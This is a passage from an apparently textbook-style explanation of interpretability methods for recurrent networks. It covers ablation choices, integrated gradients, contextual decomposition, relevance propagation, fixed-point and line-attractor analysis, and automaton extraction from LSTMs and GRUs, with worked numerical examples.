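where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose the source sequence contained five symbols and the target three. If the network now gives five responses to the target, the copied coordinates work as a count. The researchers found that the recurrent networks keep a single count, which rises as they read symbols and falls as they respond. How well the swaps worked depended on the network and the task, and some failed.

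### Is zero a neutral value?

Ablating a cell can harm the network's performance because the cell never normally takes the new value, rather than because the network has lost information it uses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect 0 to be neutral for a network. If a cell holds -0.9 for singular subjects and 0.9 for plural ones, equally often, its average is 0, a value it never takes for either.

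| Method | New value | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The cell's average over many inputs | 0 |
| Resample ablation | The cell's value for another input | -0.9 or 0.9 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that keeps the network's error lowest | Depends on the rest of the network |

The mean is no more natural than 0 for this cell, which never holds either value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resample ablation as probably the most principled method, because every replacement value occurs naturally. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares all four methods.

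Even resampling can create an unnatural state. If two cells always agree, both holding -0.9 or both 0.9, resampling one can produce (0.9, -0.9), which never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that replacing single coordinates eventually produces unnatural states unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the axes. An unnatural state is harmless if the difference does not affect the rest of the network. But it can activate pathways that the network does not normally use, and these may produce the result the researcher expected.

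Lakretz and colleagues used only zero ablation in both studies. This is a fairly mild problem for cells 988 and 776, because each in effect stores one grammatical number and stays near 0 for the other. It is more serious for cell 815, the main number cell of the Italian network, which is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. De Cao and colleagues did not assume that 0 was the right value, and their search still found cells 776 and 988. The values it found were -1.00 and 0.52 for cell 776, and 0.19 and -1.00 for cell 988.

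### Spare copies and different random seeds

Ablation can also miss a cell that matters. If two cells hold the same information and either is enough, removing one changes nothing. *The Hydra Effect* describes a related problem in language models, where other parts of the network make up for the part the researcher removed. A small effect from removing one cell is therefore weak evidence that the cell is unimportant.

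In the Italian network, removing cell 815 lowered accuracy only from 94% to 75% on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun. Lakretz and colleagues therefore ranked the cells by their individual effects and removed the top two, then the top three, and so on. They did the same with 19 more Italian networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Removing a single cell never reduced any of the 20 networks to guessing, but removing two or three always did for these sentences. Removing more lowered average accuracy to about 10%, because the networks defaulted to the singular.

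This procedure detects partial copies but could miss perfect ones. If removing either of two identical cells has no effect, both end up at the bottom of the ranking. De Cao and colleagues' search avoids this limitation because it covers combinations of cells from the start.

The 20 networks are also the best test of whether the results depend on the random seed. In 19 of them, the gates wrote to the most important cell at the subject and held its value until the verb, as in the English network. Seven of these cells used opposite signs for singular and plural, and the others responded only to plural. Grammatical gender also relied on only a few cells, and removing three reduced accuracy to near chance.

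The 2019 study reports, without figures, that its key findings for the English network also held with other seeds and training settings. De Cao and colleagues repeated their search on five English networks with different seeds. Changing the hidden state at the subject, in about five cells each time, reversed the verb in 88.7% of cases on average.

To find important units, Bau and colleagues ranked the 500 units in the top layer of a translation network's encoder by how closely each matched a unit in a separately trained network. Setting the top 50 to 0 lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while setting the bottom 50 to 0 lowered it by only 2 or 3.

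## Which past inputs produced the present memory?

A memory cell's value can be written as a weighted sum of past candidate values, but the gates and candidates also depend on earlier inputs, so the sum alone does not determine how much each input contributed.

Take an invented LSTM with one memory cell, in which positive values stand for praise. It reads "not good". The word "not" leaves -0.5 in the cell. At "good", the forget gate is practically 1, the candidate value is 0.9 and the input gate is $\sigma(2 - 4) = 0.12$. The 2 comes from "good" and the -4 from the hidden state that "not" left behind. The cell ends at

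$$-0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.9 = -0.39$$

Taken literally, the sum means that "not" contributed -0.50 and "good" contributed 0.11. But without "not", the input gate would have been $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ and the cell would hold 0.79. So "not" also kept most of "good" out of the memory, and the sum doesn't include that effect in the contribution of "not". Attribution methods divide a value among the inputs that produced it, and much of the difference between their results comes from cases like this closed gate.

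### Gradients of the memory

Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, asked how much the cell state would change if the word $\tau$ steps earlier had been slightly different. The answer is a table of gradients, with a row for each cell and a column for each coordinate of the word's vector. They averaged this table over a whole corpus and split the average into its main directions (a singular value decomposition):

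$$G_{t,\tau} = \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_{t-\tau}}, \qquad \bar G_\tau = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each $v_k$ is a direction in the space of word vectors, $u_k$ is the matching direction in the cell state, and $s_k$ is the ratio of the change along $u_k$ to a small shift along $v_k$. If $s_1 = 2$, shifting the old word's vector by 0.01 along $v_1$ moves the cell state by about 0.02 along $u_1$.

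In a 256-cell language model trained on the Penn Treebank, the links weakened sharply over about five words, but traces remained after more than 20. The largest $s_k$ shrank more slowly than the rest, so the memory became more selective with time. Pronouns had the strongest effect on the cell state (1.95), followed by nouns (1.66) and verbs (1.65). These figures are for the word the network has just read, so they measure how strongly a new word affects the cell state, not how long the effect lasts.

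The same table can track a particular property. Let $d$ be the difference between the average vectors of singular and plural nouns, scaled to length 1. Its relative memory is

$$m = \frac{\lVert \bar G_\tau\, d \rVert}{s_1}$$

which equals 1 if no direction is remembered better. For singular and plural, $m$ had dropped sharply by a delay of two words. This looks odd beside the number cells that Lakretz and colleagues found, which hold a subject's number until its verb. The networks were different, but averaging could also explain it. Most nouns in a corpus are not subjects waiting for a distant verb, and gradients with opposite signs cancel.

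Madsen (2019), in *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, used gradients of the output instead, and looked at them one prediction at a time. The networks read text character by character and predicted the whole current word, starting from the space before it. Madsen compared a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 600 units, with a Nested LSTM, in which a second LSTM replaces the simple addition that updates the cell. For each prediction, a display highlighted the earlier characters in proportion to

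$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial\, (\text{score of the correct word at step } t)}{\partial x_s} \right\rVert$$

In one passage, the word "grammar" appeared twice. The second time, the GRU predicted it from a single letter, while the other two networks needed at least four. When the networks had received only the start of "learning", the GRU's prediction was also more strongly connected to the earlier word "advanced" than the LSTM's.

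The GRU (52.0%) and the LSTM (51.4%) had similar overall accuracy, while the Nested LSTM reached 47.1%. Madsen therefore also measured accuracy by the number of letters already seen. The GRU did better with few letters, when it had to rely on earlier words, and the LSTM did better with more. This supports what the display suggested, although Madsen warns that the ranking may not carry over to other data or training settings.

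The word "schools" shows a limit of the display. When given the word's first letter, the LSTM had strong connections to words across almost the whole sentence, but its suggestions were far off. Madsen concluded that it could remember over long distances without understanding the context. But a gradient only shows that changing those words would change the score, and a network can be sensitive to words that don't improve its predictions.

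The opposite error is also possible. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports, from both theory and experiments, that maps of input importance for LSTMs fade over time and show only the later steps as important. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the experiments on artificial data with informative features placed early, in the middle or late. For an ordinary LSTM, the maps were most accurate when the features came late. A special training procedure removed this bias but also changed the network, so we can't tell from this result whether the ordinary LSTM used the early features less or the maps missed them.

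### Integrated gradients

Gradients miss inputs whose effect has levelled off. Suppose an input raised a cell from 0 to 5 while the output gate was open. The hidden value rose from 0 to 0.9999, but the slope of tanh at 5 is only 0.0002, so the gradient makes the input look irrelevant.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

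$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

$F$ can be the network's output or the value of one memory cell, as in Kratzert and colleagues' study of the cell that tracked snow. In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the path. The contributions add up to the total change in $F$, a property called completeness (the second equation).

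Integrated gradients need no special rule for gates, because any effect an input has on a gate along the path counts towards that input's attribution. In the invented example, with zero vectors as the baseline and each word's effects growing in proportion to its vector, "not" gets -0.80 and "good" gets 0.40. Closing the gate therefore lowers the attribution of "not" by an extra 0.30. "Good" gets more than 0.11 because the gate starts half open at the baseline and closes gradually along the path.

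The result depends on the path and the baseline. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$. Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics that switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between these answers seems "somewhat subjective", but argue that their method is the only one of its kind that satisfies certain reasonable conditions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness under different sets of conditions.

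Text causes the same difficulty as in activation maximisation, because the points between a baseline and a word vector are generally not words.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed a method specifically for LSTMs. It splits the memory into a part $\beta$ that comes only from a chosen word or phrase and a part $\gamma$ that involves anything else:

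$$c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Splitting a sum is easy, but the gates apply a sigmoid to a sum and then multiply the result by another value. The method works as follows for "not good", using the same invented numbers.

1. Divide the input gate among its causes. The constant comes first and gives $\sigma(0) = 0.50$. If "good" comes next, it raises the gate from 0.50 to 0.88. If it comes after "not", it raises the gate from 0.02 to 0.12. The average of the two increases is 0.24. The same calculation gives -0.62 for "not", so the gate is $0.50 + 0.24 - 0.62 = 0.12$.
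2. Multiply each part by the candidate value of 0.9, which comes from "good" alone. The products are 0.45, 0.22 and -0.56.
3. Assign the products. If the chosen phrase is "good", $\beta^c$ is $0.45 + 0.22 = 0.67$. The -0.56 involves both words, so it belongs to $\gamma^c$, as does the -0.50 that "not" had already written.
4. Repeat for the other phrases. "Not" alone gets -0.50, and "not good" as a whole gets -0.39.
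5. Subtract the single words from the phrase: $-0.39 - 0.67 + 0.50 = -0.56$. This is the interaction.

So "good" counts as praise even in a negative phrase, and the negation appears as a separate number. In a full network, the method also splits the tanh in the last LSTM equation and multiplies $\beta$ by the output weights to get a score. It does not split the output gate, because doing so did not improve the results.

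Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. They selected film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradients times inputs 0.61, and integrated gradients 0.33. Contextual decomposition's interaction scores also distinguished phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting".

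A method scores well on these tests if it gives a phrase the sentiment it would have by itself. Integrated gradients measure each word's effect in context, so a low score may partly reflect this difference in what is measured. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the decomposition is only approximate, partly because of how it divides credit between the phrase and its interactions.

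### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it backwards until it reaches the inputs. At a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each term receives a share of the relevance $R_j$ in proportion to its size:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a sum is $3 - 1 = 2$ and its relevance is 2, the terms receive relevances of about 3 and -1.

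An LSTM also multiplies gates by other values, which this rule does not cover. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving the gate nothing and the other factor, the signal, everything. For a product $z_j = z_g z_s$ of gate and signal:

$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j$$

They argued that the gate's influence is already counted, since it determines how large the product is and therefore how much relevance the product receives. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, add a mathematical reason. The approximation behind the method requires a nearby point where the product is 0. A sigmoid gate never reaches 0, so the product can be 0 only if the signal is 0.

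If candidate values depend only on the current input, this rule gives each step a share of relevance proportional to its term in the weighted sum. A step's relevance therefore shrinks with each later forget gate below 1. In a standard LSTM, some of the candidate's relevance also passes back to earlier words through the previous hidden state.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. This is a weakness, but it doesn't arise when an LSTM's cells are reordered or their signs are flipped. A flip changes the sign of both the numerator and denominator of a fraction, or of both $z_i$ and $w_{ij}$, so the relevance stays the same.

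The table adds occlusion, which replaces one input with zeros and measures how much the result changes.

| Method, applied to the invented cell | "not" | "good" | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, gate gets nothing | -0.50 | 0.11 | none | -0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | -0.80 | 0.40 | none | -0.39 |
| Contextual decomposition | -0.50 | 0.67 | -0.56 | -0.39 |
| Occlusion | -1.19 | 0.11 | none | -1.08 |

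(The rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

These methods all calculate correctly, but they account for the closed gate differently. Relevance propagation takes the gate's value as fixed and uses it only to determine how much of "good" got in. Contextual decomposition reports the gate's effect separately. Occlusion attributes the whole effect to "not", and its scores don't add up to the cell's value because it removes each word while leaving the other in place. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a flat list of scores cannot faithfully explain a time-series model's general behaviour. It proposes judging explanations by a graph of influences, which in this example could show "not" acting on the way "good" enters the memory.

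### Tests with known contributions

Nobody knows the correct attribution for real text, so Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs on arithmetic. Each input sequence contained two marked numbers among others that the network had to ignore. In one task the network added the two marked numbers, and in the other it subtracted the second from the first. The researchers trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single memory cell, until the error was almost zero.

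In subtraction, the first number should contribute its own value, the second should contribute minus its value, and everything else should contribute nothing. For a perfect method, the correlation between a number's value and its assigned contribution would therefore be 1 for the first number and -1 for the second.

| Method | Addition: first number | Subtraction: first number | Subtraction: second number | Subtraction: share of credit on the two numbers |
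|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.98 | -0.99 | 98% |
| Relevance propagation, gate gets nothing | 1.00 | 0.99 | -0.99 | 99% |
| Relevance propagation, gate gets half | 0.29 | 0.08 | -0.29 | 42% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.99 | -0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | -0.26 | -0.50 | 49% |

The order of the numbers matters in subtraction but not in addition, so an LSTM that subtracts has to use its gates to treat the numbers differently. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition failed because the gates were close to 0 or 1, where its way of splitting them is inaccurate. Occlusion probably failed because the networks had never been trained on a sequence with only one marked number.

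Gradient times input has an advantage in this test because, for a linear function such as $a - b$, the product of gradient and input is exactly each input's contribution. The test also uses the smallest possible memory. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues report that relevance propagation did worse on these tasks when the LSTM had more cells, perhaps because the gates had begun to store the numbers too.

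Ignoring the gates when assigning relevance can hide the most important event. In a simple game, a player moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM without forget or output gates learned to predict the final reward by storing the moneybag pickup in its memory and using it to open the input gate of a coin counter. Assigning no relevance to the gate gave the coins all the credit, while assigning it half the relevance gave the moneybag some credit too.

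So no rule for products is right for every LSTM. Giving the gate half of the relevance failed at subtraction but worked in the game, where the gate carried the information. *MambaLRP* (2024) uses an equal split for Mamba, a newer type of sequence model. In Mamba, multiplying gradients by inputs counts each product twice, once for each factor, and halving corrects this. Mamba's gate is not a sigmoid and can exceed 1, so there is less reason to treat it as only controlling how much signal passes through.

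### Deleting parts of the input

Another test is to delete the inputs that a method ranks highest and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly. On a scale where random deletion scores 0 and occlusion scores 100, relevance propagation scored 97 when it assigned no relevance to the gates and -3 when it assigned them half. Contextual decomposition scored 92 and gradient times input 66. The test favours occlusion, which chooses words by almost the same procedure. Gradient times input did better than contextual decomposition in the subtraction task but worse here, so a method that finds influential words may still measure their contributions badly.

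When the gates were assigned no relevance, the same LSTM's relevance scores were sensible for negated phrases. In two-word phrases such as "not good" that it classified as negative, the scores averaged 2.5 in favour of the classification for the negating word and 1.4 against it for the positive word. Unlike the invented cell, this LSTM can pass relevance to "not" through the candidate values of later words.

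For continuous signals, a program can search for the best deletion instead of trying each part in turn. It gives every moment $t$ a mask value $m_t$ between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). A typical version then minimises

$$f_c(m \odot x) + \lambda \sum_t (1 - m_t)$$

where $f_c$ is the score of the predicted class and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on deletion. The result is a small part of the signal whose removal does the most damage. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks for Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2020) describes how Westhuizen and colleagues learned such masks for an LSTM that classifies heartbeats from electrocardiograms. Of the techniques they borrowed from convolutional networks, the learned mask was the most effective. But they analysed one beat at a time, which does not work for disorders of rhythm such as premature atrial contraction, where a beat comes too early.

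Recent evaluations on sequences still favour integrated gradients and occlusion. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) ranks integrated gradients among the most reliably faithful methods for transformers, but does not cover LSTMs. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained LSTMs to predict how many cycles a simulated jet engine had left, using sensor readings from the last 30 cycles. Setting the 20% of readings ranked highest by integrated gradients to zero changed the prediction by about 36 cycles, compared with 35 for occlusion. On two harder datasets with six operating conditions, occlusion had the larger effect (61 cycles against 42, and 52 against 35). The researchers did not report the effect of zeroing a random 20%, so it is unclear how much of these changes comes from choosing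 the right readings.

They also checked whether the rankings were stable. Adding slight noise to the sensor readings barely changed the rankings, with a correlation of 0.98. But when they retrained the LSTM from a different random seed, the two networks' rankings had a correlation of only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues likewise found that attributions for electrocardiograms were unstable across variants of a model and depended only partly on what the model had learned. Two LSTMs may rely on different sensors, so disagreement between them doesn't prove the method wrong, but an engineer should read such a map as a description of one trained network rather than of the engine.

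## Can the movement of the whole state be described?

The methods described so far divide an LSTM's memory into cells, combinations of cells or contributions from past inputs. Another approach is to treat the whole state as a single point and examine how each input moves it. The next state of an LSTM depends on both the cell state and the hidden state, so a network with 500 cells has a state of 1,000 numbers. As the network reads a text, the point follows a path through a space of 1,000 dimensions.

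Researchers often draw such a path using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the recorded states vary most. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow a simple recurrent network's state through a sentence. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Visualising state space representations of LSTM networks*, likewise reduced the dimensions of LSTM states to compare them during time-series predictions. Such a drawing shows the state's path for only one input, so predicting the path for another requires knowing the rules that govern how the state moves.

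### Where the state stops moving

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, looked for these rules around fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost like a linear one, which is much easier to analyse. If the update rule is $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, the search for fixed points minimises

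$$q(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(s, x^*) - s \rVert^2$$

where $x^*$ is a constant input. The value of $q$ depends on how far the state would move in one step.

1. Run the trained network on ordinary sequences and record its states.
2. Choose $x^*$, often a vector of zeros.
3. Start from a recorded state and adjust it to lower $q$, leaving the weights alone. Repeat this from many other recorded states.
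4. Keep the states where $q$ ends at 0 (fixed points) or very near it (slow points).
5. At each of these states, calculate how a small change in every component would affect every component one step later. The results form a matrix $J$, the Jacobian.
6. Find the eigenvalues of $J$.

Near a fixed point $s^*$, the update is approximately

$$s_t - s^* \approx J\,(s_{t-1} - s^*)$$

Each real eigenvalue $\lambda$ belongs to a direction in which every step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $\lambda$. If $|\lambda|$ is smaller than 1, the distance shrinks like the content of a cell whose forget gate is $|\lambda|$, with a time constant of $\tau = |1/\ln|\lambda||$ steps. If $|\lambda|$ is larger than 1, the distance grows. A direction with an eigenvalue close to 1 can store information for a long time. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state rotate.

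Eigenvalues include the exchange of information between cells, which retention times calculated from forget gates leave out. Suppose two memory cells each keep half of their own value and receive 0.49 of the other's through the hidden state:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.49 \\ 0.49 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01. If both cells are 1 above the fixed point, both are 0.99 above it at the next step, so their sum has a time constant of about 100 steps. Their difference vanishes almost immediately. The time constant estimated from the forget gates alone would be 1.4 steps.

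Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a simple network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally sent a pulse of 1 or -1, and the matching output had to show the sign of the latest pulse. The network therefore had to store one of $2^3 = 8$ combinations. Starting from 600 recorded states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination. Another 16 were saddle points with a single unstable direction, which attract the state from every other direction and then send it one way or the other. (The last two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.)

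To test whether the saddle points mattered, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. The state came closer to a saddle point and finally crossed to the new memory. Running the network until it settled would have revealed the eight memories but not the saddle points between them.

Slow points can be as useful as true fixed points. Another of their networks had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it had to store two continuous values. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points that contained only two true fixed points. The state drifted along the sheet, but too slowly to matter much during a trial.

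### A line that adds up sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to LSTMs and other recurrent networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state. Before training, the variation was spread over many more directions.

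The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay almost on a single curve. The curve ran in the direction the output layer uses to separate positive from negative. Words such as "amazing" moved the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. Without input, the state quickly approached the curve and then stayed nearly still, an arrangement called a line attractor. A line attractor can combine many cells, so a network can have one without a single sentiment unit like the one Radford and colleagues found.

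The linear approximation explains how the LSTM adds up the evidence. A word $x$ that comes $k$ steps before the end changes the final state by approximately

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,\big(\ell_a^\top J_{\text{in}}\, x\big)$$

Here $J_{\text{in}}\,x$ is the word's immediate effect on the state. The vector $\ell_a$ picks out the part of this effect that the network stores in direction $r_a$, and $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction of that part that remains at the end. For the direction along the curve, $\lambda$ was close to 1 and the time constant was about 1,000 words. Over an average review of 175 words, this leaves 84% of the stored value, so a word near the start counts almost as much as one near the end. The next two directions had time constants of about 100 words, which leaves 17% over the same length.

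Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the networks mostly count positive and negative words. A classifier that ignores word order was nearly as accurate as the LSTM on Yelp reviews (93.4% against 95.1%) and slightly more accurate on IMDB film reviews (88.5% against 86.9%), so counting could account for most of the LSTM's accuracy.

The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. The errors accumulated over a whole review, and the approximation classified reviews much worse than the LSTM did. But a linear model trained directly on the task scored only about 3% below the LSTM, so the approximation's poor results were probably caused by the accumulated errors rather than by linearity itself.

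Counting words cannot explain how a network handles "not bad", a question the researchers left open. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies this in a GRU trained on an artificial task, in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The GRU again had a line attractor with an eigenvalue near 1. It also had separate directions in which the effects of "not" and "extremely" faded, so these words could temporarily change how the state responded to the words that followed.

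### What does the task determine?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a line attractor in nearly all their sentiment networks, whether LSTMs, GRUs or simpler designs. In a companion study, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019), they tested how far such similarities extend. They trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size, penalty on large weights and random seed. The tasks were the three-output memory task described above, producing a wave of a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

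One of the researchers' two comparisons measured how well a linear transformation could match the states of two networks given the same inputs. By this measure, networks with the same architecture or activation function were the most similar. In one case, a trained network was more similar to an untrained network than to a trained one with a different activation function. A high score on this kind of comparison is therefore weak evidence that two networks solve a task in the same way.

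The other comparison ignored the exact positions of the states. For the memory task, the researchers drew each network's fixed points as a graph. They started the network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it reached. The graphs were very similar across architectures, with the eight memories as stable points and saddle points between them. However, the researchers had discarded the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, so the comparison understates how much the networks vary.

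The networks still differed in how they added up a signal. Simple networks kept the total in one direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while LSTMs and GRUs had many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over several directions. A researcher who finds one slow direction in an LSTM should therefore check for others before concluding that that direction holds the whole total.

### Networks that depend on changing input

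A fixed-point search holds the input constant, but a network that reads text receives a new input at every step. For the sentiment networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a vector of zeros, which does not stand for any word. They got the same results with the average word vector, but that vector was very close to zero. The problem is smaller in tasks where the input stays constant for a while. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes networks that perform such tasks, with a separate search for each task period.

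In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained simple recurrent networks, not LSTMs, to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as those produced by a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model is a random process that switches between a few hidden states and produces symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. A search without input misses the main mechanism in these networks.

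Without input, every such network settled at the same single fixed point, so the noise was not knocking it between stable fixed points, one for each hidden state. With noise, the state of a network trained on a two-state model moved around a closed loop. It moved slowly through two regions, each of which favoured a different symbol, and crossed quickly between them. More variable noise made the loop larger.

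Torre and colleagues studied the network under its normal noisy input and traced the crossings to two groups of three units. When they silenced these units, the state stayed in its current region.

### Sorting requests by purpose

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, tracked the states of small networks that sort requests by purpose, such as playing music or rating a book. In a dataset with seven purposes of roughly equal frequency, each request moved the state from the centre towards an outer region, and the final states formed seven distinct clusters. In the LSTMs, the output weights for each purpose were closely aligned with the matching cluster, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.93.

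Two GRUs of different sizes had five and three stable fixed points, and two simple networks had five and four, fewer than the seven one might expect. The layout of fixed points thus varied more than in Maheswaranathan and colleagues' tasks, perhaps because the requests are short. The state has to be in the right region at the last word, but it does not have to stay there.

The researchers then trained a GRU on questions to an airline information service, about 74% of which concerned flights. It answered 93.7% of the test questions correctly but none of those about meals, which had only six training examples. The final states for several rare purposes were mixed together. The states for questions about flight numbers formed a fairly clear cluster, but the output weights pointed in a different direction, and the GRU recognised only two of the eight questions. The two failures need different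 fixes, although eight test questions are too few for a firm diagnosis.

Clusters that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be far apart in another direction. For example, the eight memories in the three-output task lie roughly at the corners of a cube, which appears to have only four corners when seen from directly above. A two-dimensional plot would therefore not have been enough to show that the rare purposes were mixed, so Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues measured the separation between clusters in nine dimensions, which captured 95% of the variation.

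PCA ranks directions by how much the state varies along them, so a direction it ranks low can still matter to the output. In Sussillo and Barak's memory network, the input pulses pushed the state in directions that the first three principal components did not show.

### From a network to a finite automaton

If the state moves between a few distinct regions, a table can describe its movement as a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each symbol, and it accepts or rejects a string after reading the last symbol. *Understanding AI from the Inside* compares today's search for circuits in language models with the work of Giles, Omlin and others, who extracted automata from recurrent networks in the 1990s.

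*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996 for extracting an automaton from a network. The method divides the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which cuts the state space into boxes. Starting from the network's initial state, a program feeds in each possible symbol, notes which box the network reaches and repeats this from every new box. The boxes become the states of the automaton.

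Omlin and Giles demonstrated this on networks with eight hidden units, where two intervals per unit give 256 boxes. With 50 units there are $2^{50}$ boxes, more than a million billion. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on their own networks, it did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete automata often had over 60,000 states.

They proposed a method that starts from the network's classifications instead. It uses L\*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987, which groups strings by what happens when different endings follow them. Suppose a network accepts any string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row.

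| State | Example string | No ending | Ending 0 | Ending 00 | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty | accept | accept | accept | B | A |
| B | 0 | accept | accept | reject | C | A |
| C | 00 | accept | reject | reject | D | A |
| D | 000 | reject | reject | reject | D | D |

The strings "1" and "01" give the same results as the empty string, so they also lead to state A. On "0010", the automaton moves from A through B, C and A to B, so it accepts the string. Once it reaches D, it rejects whatever follows.

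No one can compare the L\* automaton with the network on every possible string, so Weiss and colleagues compare it with a second, rougher automaton, built by dividing the network's states into a few regions. When the two disagree about a string, the network's own classification shows which is wrong. If it is the L\* automaton, L\* uses the string to correct it. Otherwise, the program splits one of the regions in two. Even if the two automata agree, the network may still classify some untested string differently.

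The language in the table is one of seven standard test languages. The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven from GRUs, in under two seconds each. With GRUs and LSTMs trained on 54 random languages, it recovered exactly the intended language in 36 cases.

The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the researchers could not extract a useful automaton from this network. After about three minutes, L\* had built one with 134 states that was hardly better than guessing.

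Natural language would be much harder to describe with an automaton, which needs a separate state for every combination of facts that affects what may follow. Tracking 20 independent yes-or-no facts, which an LSTM can store in 20 cells, would require more than a million states. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each state would also need 10,000 entries, one giving the next state for each word.

### A cell that counts

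Nested brackets cause a similar problem, because an automaton needs a new state for each level of nesting. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from a GRU and an LSTM trained on balanced brackets, almost every correction extended the automaton by one level, and both extractions stopped at eight levels.

An LSTM can keep such a count in one memory cell. Consider strings of a's followed by equally many b's. If the forget and input gates are both 1, and the candidate value is 1 for an "a" and -1 for a "b", the cell adds and subtracts exactly:

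| Character | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden value, output gate open | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0 |

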